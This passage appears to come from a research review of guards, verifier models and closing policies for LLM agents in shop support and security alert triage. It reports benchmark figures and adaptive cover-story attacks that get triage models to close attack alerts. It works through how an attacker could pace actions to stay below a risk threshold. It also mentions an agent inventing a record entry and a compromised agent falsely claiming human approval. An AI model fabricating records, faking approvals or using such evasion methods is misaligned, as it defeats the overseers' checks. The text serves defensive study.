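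Tool-Guard is a set of fixed checks, written from the shop's policy, that compare the proposed action with the customer records and the results of the agent's earlier lookups. It uses no language model when it runs. Policy-Guard is a separate language model that reads the policy, the whole conversation, the earlier lookups and a handwritten checklist, then passes or blocks the action.

| Average across models | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
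|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, all six models | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Failure, three older models | 46.0% | 34.0% | 32.2% |
| Failure, three newer models | 32.6% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| Attacks safely refused | 58.7% | 66.8% | 67.4% |
| Combined score for refusing attacks and serving honest customers | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

The combined score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} r_s c_s$$

where $S$ is the set of attacks. The value of $r_s$ is 1 if the agent explicitly refused the forbidden request and otherwise handled the attack safely, and 0 if it didn't. The value of $c_s$ is the share of related legitimate requests that the agent completed in separate conversations. An agent that refuses everybody therefore scores badly.

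The guards reduced failures by similar amounts, and the one-point difference is too small to rank them. They differed more in their effect on honest customers. Dividing the combined score by the share of attacks refused gives a rough success rate on legitimate requests, weighted towards scenarios where the agent resisted the attack. That rate is about 93% with no guard, 95% with Tool-Guard and 84% with Policy-Guard. Policy-Guard, the model verifier, seems to have disrupted a noticeable amount of legitimate work. A triage agent with the same problem would escalate more holiday sign-ins that had good explanations.

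The failures that remained may be less alarming than they look, because in most of the unguarded failures (22.0% of all attacks) the agent did nothing forbidden but didn't complete the permitted alternative. A guard can block a forbidden action but can't make an agent finish a permitted one, so even a perfect guard might have left the failure rate near 22%. If the guards didn't affect these incomplete cases, they stopped about half of the forbidden actions. The newer models took fewer forbidden actions even without guards, which would explain why the guards helped them less.

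Tool-Guard can't detect violations that appear only in the dialogue. A similar check in a SOC could find a valid change ticket and miss that the supposed administrator had just contradicted it in chat. But a persuasive story has no effect on a fixed check. In the refund conversation described earlier, a check that looked for the supervisor's approval in the customer's records would have found nothing and blocked the credit.

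Policy-Guard can detect contradictions in the conversation, but its input includes the attacker's story, which might mislead it. It also allows an action if an error prevents it from reaching a decision. That may be tolerable in a shop, where blocking the action would delay a customer. A SOC can block the action instead, with little downside, and send an alert to an analyst whenever the verifier fails.

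Neither guard can verify that the records are true. Hashemi Rad and colleagues treat the shop's tools and database as trustworthy, but in their own results an agent invented a technician's finding and wrote it into a record. A later check that relied on that entry would accept the invented finding. Alert triage therefore needs a change record that neither the suspect nor the agent can edit.

### A second model as judge

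A second model can also review the verdict instead of a single action. In the main test of AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' multi-agent system, every time the Judge overruled the Strategist's proposed verdict, it did so to close the alert. It never stopped the Strategist from closing an alert about a real attack, which is the mistake a confirmation step is supposed to prevent.

Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles from the system and ran it on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts here are calculated from their reported rates.

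| Who makes the final decision | Attacks missed | False alarms escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Adversary, after reviewing the proposal | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Judge, with no Adversary | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Judge, with all roles in place | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system used over five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the Strategist alone and missed the same number of attacks. The extra reviewers mainly removed false alarms, and these results provide no evidence that they protect against wrong closures, though differences of one or two missed attacks could easily be chance.

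In one missed attack on a second simulated network, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge read the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert. A cover story in the evidence would also reach all three roles.

A reviewer may be more useful if it can send the investigation back for more evidence. AIDA's Judge can do this, but the benefit depended on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, further rounds corrected seven wrong proposals and made no correct ones wrong. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong.

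### Evidence of innocence before closure

AIDA's rules place the burden of proof on closing an alert. The system needs either positive evidence that the activity is benign or a sufficiently complete investigation to close an alert, and concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate it. It records a search that returns nothing as a gap in the evidence.

This rule seems to have changed how the system investigated. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the five simpler designs made about the same number before closing as before escalating. AIDA also never reached a verdict on an attack alert without finding at least one record. Empty searches still caused problems. They occurred in only ten of AIDA's attack investigations, but those ten included four of the seven attack alerts it wrongly closed.

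An attacker could get around the rule by forging evidence of innocence, or by leaving so few traces that a thorough search finds nothing wrong. In the mail-login example described earlier, the Judge closed the alert because the surrounding history showed no sign of an attack, although it had no direct evidence that a mail client had reconnected. The alert was harmless, but a careful attacker with the right password might leave a similar history.

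The failures described so far suggest a stricter rule, under which the agent may close an alert only if:

- the evidence identifies an innocent cause
- that cause covers the account, action and time in the alert
- the evidence comes from a source that neither the suspect nor the agent can edit
- nothing else the agent found contradicts it

Under this rule, as in the change-management lookup described earlier, the agent could use a chat reply to decide where to look, but never as grounds for closing the alert.

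However, harmless activity often leaves no such evidence. The ALERT-BENCH sample includes 433 alerts about successful mail logins, all benign, and few companies keep a record explaining every login. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the simpler designs, and about 95% of the alerts it sent were real attacks. If the stricter rule added all the mail logins, analysts would receive about 53% of alerts. A SOC would probably have to reserve the rule for alerts where a wrong closure could do serious damage, or where the agent's main reason for closing is something a person said.

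### Canale's closing policy

Canale built a closing policy around a risk score that software calculates without asking the model. Detectors produce signals about a person, device or service. Each signal has a score $s$, which the system discounts according to the number of times $f$ that its rule fires per day. It then adds the discounted weight $w$ to the existing risk $r$:

$$w=\frac{s}{1+f/10} \qquad\qquad r\leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

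A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.45 if its rule fires ten times a day, but only 0.08 if the rule fires a hundred times. Risk halves every six hours, and part of each signal's weight spreads to linked accounts, devices and services.

The policy then handles each alert in order:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as an escape from a software container, go straight to an analyst.
2. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more also go to an analyst, without a call to the model.
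3. The model reads the remaining alerts and may close one only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.
4. Analysts receive everything else.

A cover story that convinces the model can't affect the first two steps, because the model plays no part in them.

Canale tested the complete pipeline on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The detectors found 127 of them, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. The model's verdicts determined whether analysts saw the other 25. An attack counts as erased if analysts see no alert about it because the model closed them all.

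| After the detectors | Attacks that reach analysts | False alarms per day | Attacks erased, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, every alert goes to an analyst | 60.7% | 17.8 | none possible |
| Policy with Gemini 4 | 60.7% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Policy with Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 60.2% | 11.1 | 1 |
| Policy with the small trained model, one supervised pass | 53.5% | 2.2 | 15 |
| Same model, then reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 7.5 | 4 |
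| Policy with the small trained model, two supervised passes | 60.7% | 10.2 | 0 |

With Gemini 4, the pipeline kept 61% of all attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. The detectors never found the other 39%, so no closing policy can recover them. The detectors found 88% of the attacks of types that Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 17% of the others.

### Where the protection came from

Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 of the 395 alerts it read that contained evidence of an attack. These closures didn't make any attack disappear, because each attack had at least one other alert left, often on a linked account or device. In one of the three periods, the same model kept 67% of attacks with the recommended detectors but only 37% with simpler ones that didn't use these links, both at 3.3 false alarms a day. The detectors therefore made more difference than the limits on the model.

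The limits on risk and confidence did help. When Canale let Gemini 4 close alerts without them, the model closed the alerts for four attacks. Adding the limits prevented all four closures but produced 2.5 more false alarms a day. Checking the risk before calling the model also avoided 19% of the calls without changing any decision.

The confidence rule is the weaker of the two limits because the model supplies the confidence number. Canale measured the stated confidences with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. The small trained model gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because all its training examples contained that number, so the rule never stopped it from closing anything.

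Some cover stories also produced enough confidence to pass. In the earlier single-alert tests, the two limits reduced the attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% over eight attempts against flash-lite, and from 17% to 8% over four attempts against Gemini 4.

A patient attacker could also try to keep the risk low. Suppose each suspicious action adds a weight of 0.5 and the attacker acts once every three hours. Ignoring links to other accounts and devices, the risk after each action settles at

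$$r=\frac{0.5}{1-0.5\times 2^{-3/6}}\approx 0.77$$

This meets the 0.7 risk threshold for raising an alert but is low enough to leave the decision to the model. Acting every hour would eventually push the risk just past 0.9. The attacker can't see the score and would have to guess the right pace, but attackers commonly act slowly as a precaution anyway.

### How much the zero results can support

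Canale then ran the adaptive attacker against the full pipeline with Gemini 4. Eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model included a field the attacker could write. The attacker targeted seven of these. For each attack, it placed one story in every field it controlled and could revise the story over four rounds. It erased none of the seven attacks. In two cases, it persuaded the model to close the targeted alert, but another alert about the same attack survived.

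Seven attacks are too few to show that the pipeline is safe. If the true success rate were $p$ and the attempts were independent, the chance of seven failures would be $(1-p)^7$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

$$p=1-0.05^{1/7}\approx 0.35$$

so the result is compatible with a success rate of about 35%. The same calculation for the 25 attacks gives an upper bound of about 11% on the rate at which the model erases attacks.

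The eighth attack shows how easily the zeros could change. It had only one alert, which Gemini 4 left open in the main test but closed when it read the alert again with no planted text.

Canale generated three more periods after fixing the design. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks at the same 5.8 false alarms a day, but this time the model erased four attacks. These periods contained no planted text, so the four erasures were ordinary mistakes. If about a fifth of the detected attacks depended on the model, as before, it erased roughly one in six of the attacks that depended on it. Canale acknowledges that the perfect result was specific to the first three periods.

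Conversation could weaken the protection further. In these tests, the attacker's text reached only some of an attack's alerts, and the model judged each alert separately, but an employee's reply can apply to all of them. If a thief persuades a triage agent that the employee is travelling and has a new laptop, and the agent remembers the exchange, it might use it as a reason to close every alert on the account. Alerts above the risk limit would still reach an analyst, but if the agent missed the attack in one of the other alerts, it might miss it in all of them.

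### Delay, workload and habitual approval

In a simulation by Canale, the SOC contained more attacks when a person reviewed every alert than when triage was automatic, but it took longer. With full review, it contained 32 of 73 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, the system isolated anything the model classified as malicious with high confidence, closed the alerts it classified as benign and sent the rest to a person. This version contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with 6 reviews a day.

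The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the real difference in speed may not be 20 minutes. Half an hour may also be long enough for a thief to finish copying a database. A SOC could pause the copying while it waits for confirmation, but this would interrupt genuine maintenance.

The simulation models how long analysts take to reach an alert, but not how carefully they read the seventieth alert of the day. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies in which analysts missed attacks and showed escalation fatigue as the number of alerts rose. The studies are evidence that workload affects judgement, but they don't measure how often analysts approve wrong closures proposed by an agent. Tsegai and colleagues leave to future work how analysts would use AIDA's records and when they would overrule it.

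AIDA's results show why analysts are likely to approve closures out of habit. It closed 1,017 alerts and was wrong about seven, so an analyst who approved every closure without reading it would be right 99.3% of the time. Checking all 1,017 would take roughly 150 to 300 hours at the 9 to 18 minutes per ticket that Banstola and colleagues recorded. Checking a random tenth would take 15 to 30 hours and would probably find at most one of the seven mistakes.

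Employees could develop the same habit. Canale's simulated company had 200 people and produced 76 alerts a day. If every alert led to a question for one employee, each person would get one every two or three days. In a real company, nearly all of these questions would be about the employee's own activity, and people would learn to say yes. Asking only about alerts that the agent can't resolve from records would help keep the answers meaningful.

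*The Future of Agentic Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes a composite scenario in which agents investigate an outage, discuss it in a chat channel, write a fix and ask the engineer on call to approve it. The paper warns against "conflating visibility (reading a chat) with control". The engineer may see only a summary if the agents did some of their work in other channels, and a compromised coordinating agent could falsely tell the others that a person had approved something.

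The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that an agent that writes a change should not be able to approve it or influence its approval. It also recommends keeping a record that links each action to the message or event that authorised it. The paper's scenario concerns software changes and it reports no measurements, but both recommendations suit alert triage. Software should deliver the analyst's approval directly, so that the agent never has to rely on a claim that an analyst has approved. The analyst should also see the original log records next to the agent's summary, because the summary may already reflect a false claim.

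The paper lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, as an open research problem. It suggests that review screens should slow people down when the agent's confidence is low or its reasoning has gaps. That would help when the agent is unsure, but it could miss a successful cover story, because some of the stories in Canale's tests left the model's confidence at 90% or higher. It might be better to require closer review of any closure that depends on a claim from the account under suspicion. These should be a small fraction of all closures, so an analyst might have time to check them properly.
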